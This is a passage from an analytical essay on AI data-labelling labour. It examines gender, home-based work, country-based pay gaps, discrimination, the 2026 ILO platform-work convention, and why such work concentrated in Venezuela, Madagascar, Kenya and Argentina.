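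Childcare mattered more in the West Bengal experiment than in the Mumbai one. In West Bengal, being able to combine the job with childcare accounted for about half of the extra acceptances. In Mumbai, caring duties barely affected the choice between home and office, but the offices there admitted children, which had already removed much of the problem. Admitting children may therefore make childcare less of a barrier to office work, but leave a husband's or neighbour's disapproval in place.

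Some of those involved have an interest in the results. Karya provided the jobs in West Bengal, and the Karya Institute's *Realising the Potential of Digital Work* promotes such work as a way out of poverty for Indian women who rarely leave home. Jalota founded the charity that helped to run the Mumbai jobs. But a sponsor's interests have less room to affect the results when participants are assigned at random than when researchers choose whom to interview, and the West Bengal team registered its design in advance.

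### Pride and family support in Latin America

Workers in Latin America describe much more support at home. For *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 workers on the microtask platform Toloka. Half were women, and the workers lived in 16 countries, 36 per cent of them in Venezuela. Many said their family and friends respected the work, especially once they saw the income. One said relatives gave them the time and space to do it, and another said it was an accepted excuse for missing family events. A housewife whose only income came from Toloka expected it to help her become independent one day.

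Altogether 73 per cent agreed that the work had contributed to their financial independence. For many other questions, Williams and colleagues report only average scores. These are hard to interpret because a 1 means complete disagreement in one description of the scale and agreement in another. The written answers suggest that the first description is correct.

Williams and colleagues expected women to report more difficulties than men, but most respondents did not think that gender affected their results. One dismissed the idea as "an ideological creation". The researchers conclude that workers would resist tools designed for one gender, although the answers they quote are about whether gender matters, not about tools. Respondents may also be wrong about their own platform. The pay gap on MTurk became visible only when researchers compared the records of thousands of people.

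Williams and colleagues contrast supportive Latin American families with restrictive Indian ones, but the people surveyed differ in more than culture. In the Latin American sample, 59 per cent were single, everyone had a computer and knew English, and their housing suggested that most were middle-class. Varanasi and colleagues studied low-income women. A single graduate in Caracas may have more freedom than a poor married woman in India because of differences in income, education and marital status that also exist within each country. The Toloka survey also reveals little about childcare, since its results do not separate parents from other people, and its organisers acknowledge that 100 workers cannot represent the region.

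### A trap or the best option open?

Researchers disagree about whether home-based platform work helps women. Critics say it traps women in isolated, poorly paid tasks while their families go on leaving the housework to them because they are at home. Tubaro and colleagues lean this way and call the tasks "the hidden housework" of the digital economy. Others see the work as the best option for women who cannot take an ordinary job.

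*Assessing gender inequality in digital labour platforms in Europe* (Rodríguez-Modroño, Pesole and López-Igual, 2022) sets out the argument that platforms can admit people whom other employers shut out and let workers fit tasks around a child's day. It also gives the counterargument that some platforms suspend people who are not available when clients need them, which is hard to combine with caring for anyone. The paper's analysis of a European Commission survey in 16 countries found that women had slightly worse earnings and conditions than men, but it covered all kinds of platform work, including in-person work.

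Some feminist scholars object to treating platform work as a step down. They argue that secure full-time employment was normal only for white workers in rich countries during part of the twentieth century, and that women, migrants and most people in poorer countries have always had insecure work. For these groups, they say, a platform may be an extra source of income that reduces their risks.

How much working from home matters depends largely on what a woman would otherwise do. In West Bengal, the most flexible job drew in 48 per cent of women and the office job 15 per cent, so an offer of home work determined whether about a third of them took a job. In France, most women on the platform already had a job and were deciding whether some extra income was worth giving up leisure. When asked for their three main reasons for doing the tasks, 12 per cent of women and 11 per cent of men there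 said they could only work from home, while 41 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men said they preferred to. Most of the French women do not seem to have been confined to working from home, though some who were might have ranked money and convenience higher.

Ho and colleagues came close to testing whether this work traps women by making it harder to move on to other jobs. They returned to the West Bengal women two to three months later with new offers, including sewing masks and making jewellery. Women who had earlier been offered a more flexible job were 5 percentage points more likely to start the new one. Among women offered office work the second time, those who had earlier been offered a more flexible job were 8 points more likely to start than those who had received no earlier offer. The researchers call home-based work a "gateway" to jobs outside the home.

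The experiment also gives some evidence that families can change. Children in households that received a job offer were 9 percentage points more likely to say that their father had helped with cooking, cleaning or childcare that month. In households without an offer, 42 per cent of children said their father never did.

These effects are modest, and they are the only ones here that come from following women over time. They were measured over a few months, in short jobs that researchers arranged, so they do not show whether anyone went on to a lasting career. The French housework figures describe a longer-term situation, but they cannot show whether platform work caused the unequal division of chores or fitted around it. Platform work probably did not cause much of the inequality, since the gap was about the same among French people in general.

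A woman's preference for working from home may also change once she has tried a job. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Learning from Job Offers*, point out that women who have never done paid work may find it hard to judge which jobs would suit them. Surveys of what these women want may therefore not predict what they would choose later.

Home-based work can be a woman's best option and still leave her open to exploitation. In Mumbai, Jalota and Ho offered women jobs with maximum monthly earnings of $60, $150 or $300. Higher pay did not raise the number who accepted, and the women were twice as likely to take low-paid work at home as an office job paying five times as much. A company hiring women like them would have little reason to offer more than $60. Husbands in a parallel experiment responded to higher pay and did not mind where they worked.

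## How does a worker's country affect pay and access to tasks?

Hara, Milland and colleagues (2019), in *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk*, matched logs of people's work with a survey of their backgrounds and found that workers in the United States earned an average of $3.01 an hour on MTurk, while workers in India earned $1.41. A task pays the same to everyone who can take it, so the difference, like the gap between women and men, must come from the tasks people did, the time they took, or both. Requesters can limit a task to certain countries, which leaves workers elsewhere with fewer tasks to choose from, and people who read English slowly or have a poor connection need more time. The two averages don't show how much each of these contributes.

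Some companies that recruit people to train chatbots go further than MTurk by setting different pay rates for different countries, and some do not recruit in certain countries at all.

### Tasks open only in some countries

Remote jobs are seldom open to people everywhere. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings at dozens of companies in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Of these, 96 per cent were remote but only 18 per cent were open worldwide. The figures are for advertisements, each of which may recruit one person or several hundred. Most small tasks on microtask platforms never appear on job boards.

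Some location limits follow from the work itself. A company that needs help with American law will look for lawyers licensed in the United States, and a client may want ratings from people in the countries where it sells. Other advertisements require advanced skills and also limit location. Outlier, an AI-training platform, belongs to the labelling company Scale AI. Its advertisement *Shape How Frontier AI Reasons About Machine Learning* offers up to $150 an hour to experts who also know Arabic, but only in the United States, Britain, Canada and five other countries.

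Skill seems less likely to explain the country limits on a task that the platform Mindrift advertised in December 2026. According to AITraining.jobs' *Record Videos at Home for AI*, the task paid $70 for recording a set of short videos at home with an iPhone and a television. People could apply from the United States and 17 European Union countries. The client may have wanted homes that look like its customers', which would be a sensible reason, but the limits still excluded workers in places such as Manila who had the same equipment.

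### Rates that depend on location

Outlier says its rates depend on location, expertise and the needs of the project. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the German research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the company pays the customary rate in each country, so pay is much higher in Europe and the United States than in poorer countries.

Reliable pay figures for each country are scarce. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people selling access to other people's Outlier accounts. One seller offered an account registered in the EU that he said paid $35 an hour. Another offered an Indian account for $25 in total, but doubted anyone would buy it because pay in India was so low. These offers show roughly what workers believe an account in a given country is worth, but the $35 figure is weak evidence because the seller took $100 from the reporters and never handed over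 the account. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, which summarises press reports from about 2023, gives pay ranging from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States. Those figures cover different kinds of task, so they do not show how much the same worker would gain by moving.

Current advertisements also make it hard to separate the effect of a worker's country from the effects of task and employer. AITraining.jobs' *Data Annotator* describes a job at the company micro1 that pays $6 to $10 an hour and is open in most countries. The median rate across the whole board is $50, but that includes jobs for doctors and programmers. Rates also vary widely within one country. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* covers jobs open to people in the United States. For work in law, medicine and finance, the best-paying company advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. Isolating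 the effect of country requires comparing people who do the same task for the same employer.

The paper on *GENDIS*, a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, gives enough detail for such a comparison. Nine annotators each labelled 3,200 comments under the same instructions, which took them about 10 to 12 hours. Their pay followed an institution's daily rates for short-term consultants, which depend on the consultant's country and level. The table adds an estimate of what each person received for the whole job, assuming 11 hours of work and eight-hour days. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

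| | India | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | $4.40 | $8.60 | $10.47 to $13.92 |
| Estimated pay for 3,200 comments | $6 | $12 | $14 to $19 |
| Agreement on whether a comment refers to gender | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The Kenyans earned at least 2.4 times as much per day as the Indians, although India has the higher average income. Local prices are unlikely to explain this, because Kenyan prices would have to be 2.4 times Indian ones. Seniority may explain part of it. The Indian team were all in their twenties and still studying, while the Kenyans included people with degrees in engineering and law. Quality does not seem to explain it, at least by this measure, since the Indian annotators agreed with one another as often as the Kenyans did. (Agreement is an imperfect guide to quality, and many of the Nigerian comments were hard to classify.)

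### Platforms that leave a country

Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for image labelling and similar work, stopped all its business in Kenya in March 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch. It had operated there on a large scale. A worker who had spent months passing its training courses and building a record could not take that record to another platform.

A company can also exclude a country from the start. *Accepted Locations*, an unsigned document dated April 2025, lists about 118 countries and territories from which people could work for Outlier. It includes Haiti, Madagascar and Venezuela but not Kenya, Nigeria or Pakistan, so poverty alone does not explain the omissions. The list is only a rough guide, because it is unverified and Outlier's *Become the expert that AI learns from* advertises a presence in 52 countries.

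Fraud may be one reason companies exclude a country. A Kenyan who managed a team of workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If many false accounts come from one place, a company may find it cheaper to refuse everyone there, including honest applicants, than to check each person.

Some Kenyans kept working on these platforms after the closure by using accounts registered in other countries. When AlgorithmWatch's reporters advertised for people to do Outlier tasks on such an account for 40 per cent of the earnings, six Kenyans replied. One said he had been working on a Canadian account, whose owner gave him half the earnings. Another said they had used an Italian account. Both were looking for work when they made these claims, though they showed the reporters images as proof. If the claims are true, the closure turned workers with their own accounts into subcontractors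 who give up half or more of their pay, have no contract and could lose access to the account at any time.

### Payment and equipment

Workers who can get well-paid tasks may still have trouble collecting the money. Egyptian workers described this problem in the focus groups for *Data Work in Egypt*. Clickworker paid through PayPal, and one worker could not open a bank account to receive the money because the banks said they no longer dealt with PayPal. The alternative was a card from the Egyptian post office, which cost 120 pounds to set up and about 15 pounds a quarter to keep.

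At the exchange rate Raymond and her co-authors use, the 120 pounds for the card is about $2.50, or two hours' pay at the average Egyptian rate. That is a minor cost for someone who works every day, but a large share of the respondents had earned less than $10 in three months, so the card could cost them a quarter or more of their earnings. The 120 people who used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates had no obvious protection if an intermediary kept their money.

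Equipment is another barrier, and researchers have measured it less. Reading sentences aloud works well on a phone, as the Karya jobs in West Bengal showed. Drawing exact outlines around vehicles is much easier with a mouse and a large screen, so people who have only a phone are mostly limited to simpler tasks. Mindrift's video task required both a particular phone and a television. Surveys of existing workers are a poor way to count the people these requirements exclude. For example, all 100 respondents in the Latin American survey of Toloka workers had a computer, but that may mean only that people without one seldom join or stay.

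### Do clients discriminate by country?

The barriers described so far apply to whole countries, but clients on freelancing platforms choose between individuals, so researchers can test whether a worker's location counts against them when other things are equal. *Geographical Discrimination in Digital Labor Platforms* (Galperin and Greppi, 2017) tests this using internal records from Nubelo, a Spanish-language platform where people bid for short contracts in programming, design, writing and similar work. Employers could see each bidder's name and country of residence.

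Workers in Spain were 37 per cent of the workforce but won 65 per cent of the contracts that Spanish employers offered. To find out why, Galperin and Greppi analysed 46,799 bids for 2,500 Spanish jobs that had attracted both Spanish and foreign bidders. They compared bidders for the same job, and held constant:

- the price and timing of the bid
- the worker's number of previous contracts, and whether earlier clients had rated them well
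- whether the worker had filled in at least 80 per cent of the online profile
- whether the worker had been hired by this employer before, and how often the employer had hired from the worker's country

Even after all these adjustments, living outside Spain lowered a bidder's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points. The average chance was 5.3 per cent, so Galperin and Greppi describe foreigners as 42 per cent less likely to win. But that average includes the foreigners. Compared with a similar Spanish bidder, their chance was between 29 and 42 per cent lower. Higher bids do not explain the gap, because when a Spaniard won, the losing foreign bids were on average 14 per cent lower. The employer therefore paid about 16 per cent more to hire in Spain.

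An American client who avoids workers in the Philippines might only be avoiding the effort of communicating across languages and time zones. Nubelo is a good place for this test because nearly everyone on it spoke Spanish, so language could hardly matter. Controlling for the time of the bid did not change the main result.

Galperin and Greppi attribute the penalty to statistical discrimination, in which an employer who knows little about an individual judges them by the supposed average of their group, rather than taste-based discrimination, in which the employer simply prefers not to hire foreigners. They cite a fall in the penalty from 2.8 to 2.2 points when they controlled for clients' ratings, but this would also happen if Spaniards merely had more good ratings. Better evidence is that the premium for Spaniards was larger on jobs where no bidder had a previous contract, and about three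 times as large among poorly rated bidders as among well-rated ones. Employers who simply disliked foreigners would have no reason to penalise them less for having a good record.

Most of the penalty remained, however, after Galperin and Greppi made all their adjustments. They could not measure everything an employer saw. Their model includes how complete a profile was but not how good the portfolio was, so if Spanish designers had better portfolios, part of the penalty would reflect quality. *Discrimination in online contracting* (Galperin, Viecens and Greppi, 2015), an earlier analysis of Nubelo, put the penalty at 15 per cent in its most cautious estimate, so the size of the penalty depends a good deal on the method. The earlier study found no discrimination against women.

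The comparison also grouped workers by where they lived, not by ancestry. A Peruvian designer in Madrid counted as a worker in Spain, so the results cannot show whether employers treated her the same as Spanish-born workers. Spanish employers who hired abroad spread their contracts across Latin American countries roughly in proportion to the number of workers in each, which suggests a preference for workers in Spain more than a ranking of the other countries.

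Nubelo's figures do not apply to data work, because clients on microtask platforms rarely choose individual workers. The explanation for those figures, that clients judge people by their group, may apply better. A requester who closes a task to a whole country is doing the same, but good ratings cannot correct that judgment because excluded workers never get to earn them. Foreign workers on Nubelo also gave up sooner. Three months after joining, Spaniards were about one and a half times as likely as foreign workers to be active.

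### Is lower pay unfair if it buys as much?

Companies that pay by location usually defend it by comparing pay with local standards. Scale AI told the news agency AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. The argument is that wages matter for what they buy, so if food and rent in India cost less than half of what they cost in the United States, an Indian worker can earn less than half the American wage and be no worse off.

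Indian workers on MTurk averaged $1.41 an hour, 47 per cent of the American average of $3.01, so the two wages buy the same amount if Indian prices are 47 per cent of American ones. If a basket of goods cost $100 in the United States and $30 in India (an assumed figure), the average American would have to work 33 hours to buy it and the average Indian 21. If it cost $60 in India, the Indian would need 43 hours. Economists generally put India's price level well below 47 per cent of the American level, so on this reasoning the average Indian on MTurk was better paid than the average American in terms of what the wage could buy. The American was badly paid too, at less than half the federal minimum wage.

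One reply is that data workers have to buy some things at world prices. A laptop costs about as much in India as in the United States, and at these wages a $400 laptop takes an American 133 hours to earn and an Indian 284. If $30 of the $100 American basket in the example went on such goods, and the other $70 worth cost 30 per cent as much in India, or $21, the Indian basket would cost $51. It would take 36 hours to earn, longer than in the United States. Under these assumptions the Indian worker's advantage disappears once goods at world prices make up about $24 of the $100. Few poor households spend that much of their budget on equipment, so this matters most to workers who must buy a computer before they can start, or who are saving to study abroad.

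Another reply is to judge pay by whether it supports a decent life where the worker lives, rather than by comparison with America. An adequate hourly rate can still fail this test if there is too little work. In the Egyptian survey, the average hourly rate was ordinary for Egypt, but respondents found so little work that they earned only about 40 per cent of the minimum wage.

Unpaid time can also bring pay below the minimum wage a platform promises to match. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, people who worked for Outlier estimated their real hourly pay after counting training, meetings and administration. A worker in Portugal put it at about $4, one in the United States at less than $5 and one in Germany at $7, all below the legal minimum in those countries. These are individual estimates, and the workers may have had worse experiences than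 most.

The most demanding reply is that equal output deserves equal pay. A correct label is just as useful to a client whether it was made in Kenya or Canada, and a company that pays the Kenyan worker less keeps the difference or passes it on to the client. The trade in accounts gives this some support, because it suggests that companies accept Kenyan work at Canadian rates when they believe a Canadian did it. Some of the Egyptian workers held a similar view and believed that their nationality lowered their pay.

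With equal pay, however, workers in poorer countries could lose their jobs. Many clients send work abroad because it is cheaper there, and on Nubelo foreign bidders lost to Spaniards even when they asked for 14 per cent less. At equal prices they would presumably have lost more often. This is a strong objection to a single world rate, but a weaker one to raising the lowest rates. If a company pays $35 in Europe and a few dollars in India, it could double the Indian rate and still keep most of the saving. No published experiment shows how far rates could rise before clients stopped hiring.

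The purchasing-power argument is a good answer to the claim that a gap in dollar pay proves unfairness by itself. It does not help justify the other differences between countries, because low prices in Nairobi don't compensate workers for tasks that Kenyans cannot take or money that an intermediary holds back.

### The ILO convention of 2026

ILO members adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The treaty, Convention 193, applies to online work such as data labelling and content moderation as well as driving and delivery. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the United States and New Zealand voted against it and Britain abstained.

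The preamble to the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) acknowledges that clients, workers and platforms may be in different countries. Under Article 19, the law of the country where a person works should "preferably" govern the terms, taking account of the contract, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise. For someone in Kenya who labels images for an American platform, that points to Kenyan standards. In effect, the convention accepts local standards as the benchmark and does not require equal pay across borders.

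The ILO's convention on platform labour also does not guarantee most platform workers a minimum wage. Article 10 requires one only for people in an employment relationship and asks governments to consider extending it to others. Most people on microtask platforms are independent contractors. Governments must also take measures to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, so some contractors could gain employee status. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls the result a compromise, in which labour groups conceded some demands to companies and the governments that sided with them.

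The convention commits governments to eliminating discrimination in employment and occupation, and Article 17 requires them to prohibit platforms from closing accounts on discriminatory grounds, but it does not define discrimination. The ILO's main treaty on discrimination, Convention 111 of 1958, covers distinctions based on race and "national extraction", which the organisation's experts interpret as birthplace, ancestry or foreign origin. That would include a platform dismissing workers in Germany because they were born in Syria, but probably not one paying everyone in India less than workers elsewhere, whatever their ancestry.

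The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the first two ratify, in June 2027 at the earliest. Negotiators ran out of time to finish an accompanying recommendation with more detailed guidance. Each country that ratifies will have to apply the rules to platforms operating in its territory, but a company with no office there may dispute that it operates there.

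A platform could also respond to stricter rules by refusing workers from the country that adopts them. The unsigned list of places from which Outlier accepted workers in 2025 covered the United States except for California, New Jersey and New York. California and New Jersey may have been left out because they have unusually strict tests of who counts as an independent contractor. Workers in those states can look for other jobs in a rich economy, but data workers in Kenya and Egypt have fewer alternatives, which their governments would have to consider if they enforced the convention firmly.

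## Why did the work settle in Venezuela, Kenya, Madagascar and countries like them?

Platforms sometimes seek out workers in a particular country. From March 2020 to April 2021, Scale AI's platform Remotasks ran a programme for Venezuelans that offered training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro describe it in *How do platforms pay data workers?* as an experiment to attract workers from a country in deep crisis.

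Critics of the industry argue that companies generally find data workers where economic crisis, colonial ties and a shared language make skilled labour cheap. Researchers can check these conditions separately, because few countries meet all of them. Venezuela had an economic crisis, but it was a Spanish colony and its data workers' clients are mostly American. Madagascar was a French colony, and its labelling companies work mainly for French clients.

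Most of the evidence comes from interviews with workers, who can explain why they took a job but rarely know why a company chose their country.

### Dollar pay and a collapsing currency

Researchers used to associate online work with countries that had large outsourcing industries, such as India, the Philippines and Bangladesh. Around 2018 Florian Schmidt, who studies the platform economy, analysed traffic to data-work websites and noticed that much of it came from Venezuela, but he could not say why. Julian Posada, a Colombian sociologist now at Yale University, heard about the finding at a conference and made it the subject of his doctorate, as he recalls in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*.

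Posada interviewed 38 workers online in 2021, nearly all in Venezuela. In *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, he says he recruited them mostly through eleven social media groups because the three platforms they used were closed to outside researchers. His book *Platform Extractivism* (2026) combines the interviews with web-traffic data and the instructions workers received.

While oil prices were high, Venezuela had money to spend on education, and under President Hugo Chávez the government gave schoolchildren free laptops and taught people to use them. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) describes how fluctuating oil prices, political instability and sanctions then pushed the country into a severe crisis from the mid-2010s. By 2020 inflation was about 3,000 per cent a year, a rate at which savings lose 97 per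 cent of their value in a year. Melba, a retired employee of the state oil company, told Posada that her monthly pension was worth about $1 and would not buy half a dozen eggs.

Platforms paid in dollars. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) reports that Venezuelan data workers earned $15 to $60 a week, about $20 on average. The workers said the minimum wage in March 2021 was about $1 a month, so a typical week on the platforms paid about as much as 20 months at the minimum wage. This comparison makes platform work look better than it was, because few people could have lived on the minimum wage and many already relied on informal work priced in dollars. Still, one worker, Rodrigo, had given up his job as an IT consultant because he could earn dollars only online.

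Surveys also suggest that the crisis led Venezuelans to take up this work. On CrowdFlower, the share of Venezuelan workers who said the platform was their main source of income rose sharply between 2016 and 2017. When Casilli and colleagues surveyed 283 Venezuelans on Microworkers and Clickworker between 2020 and 2022, three-quarters relied mainly on data work for their income. The platforms differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Two-thirds of the respondents in the later survey were men, and more than half had degrees, often in engineering or computing.

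Venezuelans may have come to the platforms before companies chose their country. Casilli and colleagues date the rush of Venezuelans onto international platforms to about 2017, three years before Remotasks launched its programme, so Remotasks seems to have followed workers who were already there. On an open platform, clients don't have to pick a country, because people who badly need dollars will sign up and accept rates that others refuse.

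### María and Rogelio's family

*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada 2026), a book excerpt, describes María, an administrative technician, and Rogelio, a computer science teacher, who had moved to Colombia with their children to escape the crisis. She worked in a nail salon and he sold goods in the street until the pandemic ended both jobs, and the family went home.

A friend told them about Remotasks and another platform, Hive. Their 13-year-old son tried Hive first, labelling cars, signs and roads on one of the old government laptops, and earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over $2 on his first day and moved it to PayPal to check that the money was real. Soon everyone but the youngest of the four children was taking turns working on two computers. María told Posada that the children "just fill in", for example while she and Rogelio cooked lunch.

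In December 2020 the family earned $20 in one day from a well-paid task, labelling objects in apartments. By early 2021 that task had disappeared and pay for other tasks had fallen sharply. The family could no longer earn the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their money, and had to look for other income.

Records that Remotasks gave to Posada and colleagues show a similar rise and fall. The crisis had made people available for this work, and the number of Venezuelans in the special programme grew throughout 2020. For many of them, the programme became the main source of income. The platform then capped paid hours and applied unclear rules on bonuses and penalties. Participation dropped in 2021 despite the crisis, and Remotasks closed the programme.

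Workers relied partly on their relatives' labour. In most of the households Posada studied, someone who did no platform work, usually a woman, did much of the cooking, cleaning and shopping. Eduardo could stay online because his wife, mother and aunt did most of the housework. Women in France did platform tasks on top of their own housework, while in these families women's housework often freed someone else to do data work.

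Getting paid also took effort. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) examines the chain of companies and traders between platforms and workers. Wages arrived in digital wallets as dollars or cryptocurrency, and local traders exchanged them for bolívares at a rate that changed several times a day. To find traders they could trust, some workers paid $3 to $5 a month to join private groups that checked every member's identity.

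One digital wallet used facial recognition to verify its customers. Roberto, a Black worker, waited a month for approval while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada links the delay to facial recognition's poor accuracy on darker skin, which other researchers have documented. This is one man's experience, but it shows one way race could affect workers within a single country, and it would not show up in a survey that recorded only nationality.

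Creating this workforce took both hardship and the education, computers and power supply that the Venezuelan state had paid for in better times, although blackouts were frequent. The platforms paid no tax in Venezuela. Posada calls the arrangement extractivism, a term for economies organised around taking raw materials out of a region, because companies draw on what Venezuelans built and put little back.

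### French companies and Malagasy annotators

Madagascar is a test case for the colonial part of the claim because it was a French colony until 1960 and many educated people there speak French. In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) traced two French products back to the people who label their data. They interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups, and gave the companies pseudonyms.

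The first product is a canteen till that recognises the dishes on a customer's tray. The Malagasy company that labels its pictures has about 100 workers and works mainly for two French clients. The start-up's managers considered Amazon's platform but rejected it because they thought the quality was poor. They wanted annotators who would build up expertise, and the chief executive said he preferred to "keep a hand on almost-employees".

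The second product adds software to a shop's cameras to detect theft. Annotators in Madagascar received clips of six to eight seconds and had less than a minute to decide whether somebody was stealing. If they chose "theft", an alert went to the shop's staff. Teams worked in shifts through nights and weekends. Le Ludec and colleagues concluded that the annotators were acting as remote security guards for a service the company sold as automatic. The researchers suspect that the software did little more than pick out human figures.

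Wages explain much of the choice. Le Ludec and colleagues estimate that pay at such companies ranges from $0.41 an hour for a basic annotator to $1.70 for a manager. They also give these wages as $50 to $200 for a forty-hour week, which is about three times as much per hour, so one set of figures must be wrong. According to the canteen start-up, annotation takes 1 to 5 per cent of a project's budget. If annotation cost ten times as much in France, the whole project would cost 9 to 45 per cent more. Doubling the Malagasy annotation budget would add only 1 to 5 per cent. The French company needs labour far cheaper than French labour, but it could afford to pay Malagasy annotators much more.

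To explain why French firms chose Madagascar over other low-wage countries, Casilli and colleagues point to government policies that have encouraged exports since the 1990s. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that free-trade zones helped the country become the second-largest provider of computing services in French-speaking Africa. Malagasy companies that already answered telephones and entered data for French clients began selling labelling too. Home internet is expensive, which kept most people off the global platforms and made offices the practical place for the work.

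Casilli and colleagues collected 296 questionnaires from employees of labelling companies in Madagascar. Three-quarters of the respondents had a higher education degree, and more than two-thirds were men. Many saw the job as their first step into formal employment, but French clients kept control of production and left few management posts for local staff. Some management posts went to contractors in French-speaking North Africa.

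A shared language is a good explanation in this case, but the theft-detection company is a partial exception. It used three labelling companies in Madagascar and one in Indonesia, a former Dutch colony where few people speak French. Workers don't need fluent French to recognise someone slipping a bottle into a coat, so language may matter less for labelling video than for text or customer service.

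The Madagascar study offers only indirect support for the claim that AI reproduces colonial relations, though people often cite it as proof. Le Ludec and colleagues say they left the post-colonial side of the relationship for later work, and conclude that companies outsource mainly to minimise wages. In The Conversation, members of the project describe the use of workers in former French colonies as a continuation of established outsourcing trends.

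### American categories in Latin America

Miceli and Posada studied whose view of the world goes into the data. They collected 210 instruction documents and did 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a labelling company in Argentina that they call Alamo.

One facial recognition task asked workers to determine the race of people in photographs. The choices were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. These American categories made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. A Black Venezuelan, for instance, might fit both "African American" and "Latinx or Hispanic", or neither. In other tasks "foreign language" meant any language except English, and every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the United States Postal Service.

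Workers who disagreed with a client's rules could lose money. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who had to mark hateful posts, said that a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under those rules. If he had followed his own judgement, the platform would have treated his answer as an error. Some workers were told in their instructions that they would get no pay and lose access if they gave low-quality answers. On one platform, new workers attended an unpaid "boot camp", where trainers told them to think like a machine.

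This is good evidence that clients' categories override the labellers' own. It is weaker evidence of a specifically colonial relationship, because Miceli and Posada did not interview workers in the United States. An American on the same platform would have received the same instructions and risked the same ban, though the categories would have been more familiar. Clients that intended to sell in the United States also had a commercial reason to follow American law and usage. Miceli and Posada interpret the race categories partly as an attempt to reduce legal risk there, at the expense of groups that American law does not protect.

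The instructions also give reason to doubt that clients go to Latin America for its skills. Most of the workers knew little English, so they relied on Google Translate or colleagues' Spanish guides to understand them. A company that valued the workers' knowledge of the region would presumably have translated the instructions and asked for their opinion. On platforms, clients seem to have treated workers as interchangeable. At Alamo, by contrast, managers helped the biggest client write the instructions, and on one project the workers chose the Spanish names for vehicles.

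Alamo is also a counterexample to the claim that companies look for skilled people who will work for low pay because of a crisis. It practises impact sourcing, which means deliberately giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people and presenting this as a social benefit. Its 400 or so workers came from slums in and around Buenos Aires, and a manager said that the company preferred not to hire applicants who could find a job elsewhere. They earned the legal minimum wage, about $1.70 an hour in 2019.

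In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), researchers ask whether Argentina's financial troubles would draw people into data work as Venezuela's had. Alamo's workers were also drawn by a steady wage and a desk job. A third of Argentine employees work off the books, and many at Alamo came from families that lived on informal cleaning or building work. Some were proud of the job, and the workers had organised to win permanent contracts with benefits.

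### Who Africa's labelling companies work for

Pidoux and colleagues mapped labelling companies across Africa and conclude that the companies work mainly for North American and European clients. Studies of single countries can't show how far this pattern extends.

The finding that work flows from south to north is plausible and agrees with the interviews in Madagascar, but the map does not measure how much of the work goes abroad. Pidoux and colleagues had client information for only seven firms, and one of these, Realm Digital, works for the South African companies Standard Bank and Vodacom. Of the 17 firms on the map, six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Only ten of the 17 currently have operations in Africa, and these ten account for all 43 countries where the map shows data work.

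African entrepreneurs and governments have helped to bring the work in, as company headquarters in Nairobi and Mauritius show. A local headquarters does not prove that Africans control the business, since the firm can depend entirely on one foreign client. Kenya has promoted outsourcing as a way to reduce youth unemployment, and Pidoux and colleagues connect that policy to officials' welcome for companies such as Sama. Navajo leaders courted Fairchild for similar reasons.

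The German government's development agency, GIZ (2026), says data work is concentrated in Africa and Asia because jobs are scarce, youth unemployment is high and regulation is weak. These conditions help explain why people accept the work. But dozens of countries share them, including many with little data work, so they cannot explain why clients chose Kenya in particular.

### Coloniality, racial capitalism and "digital apartheid"

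The colonial interpretation draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (not the co-author of the Remotasks study). Quijano argued that colonial rule sorted people by race and assigned them different kinds of labour, and that this order survived independence. He called this order the colonial matrix of power. It includes control of land and work, political authority, gender and sexuality, and what counts as knowledge.

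Scholars who apply his idea to AI argue that the industry keeps its secure, well-paid jobs in Western technology centres and sends insecure and harmful jobs to formerly colonised countries. They also argue that AI systems present Western categories as universal. The race labels that Miceli and Posada found support this second argument even if the client's motive was commercial, because the labels still had that effect.

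The argument from racial capitalism makes a stronger causal claim, that data work is cheap in Kenya partly because companies and their customers regard Kenyans' time, or their distress, as worth less. The studies in Venezuela, Argentina and Madagascar report no client explaining a location by what its people are supposedly like, as Fairchild did with the Navajo. The French managers they quote talk about cost, quality and control. Managers may not voice such beliefs to a visiting researcher, so this evidence doesn't settle the question.

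Pidoux and colleagues take the phrase "digital apartheid" from the AI security researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. They apply it to an industry in which Africans suffer psychological harm from removing harmful posts for users in rich countries, while the platforms spend little on moderating posts in African languages. During the war in Tigray, in Ethiopia, for example, incitement to violence spread online with little moderation.

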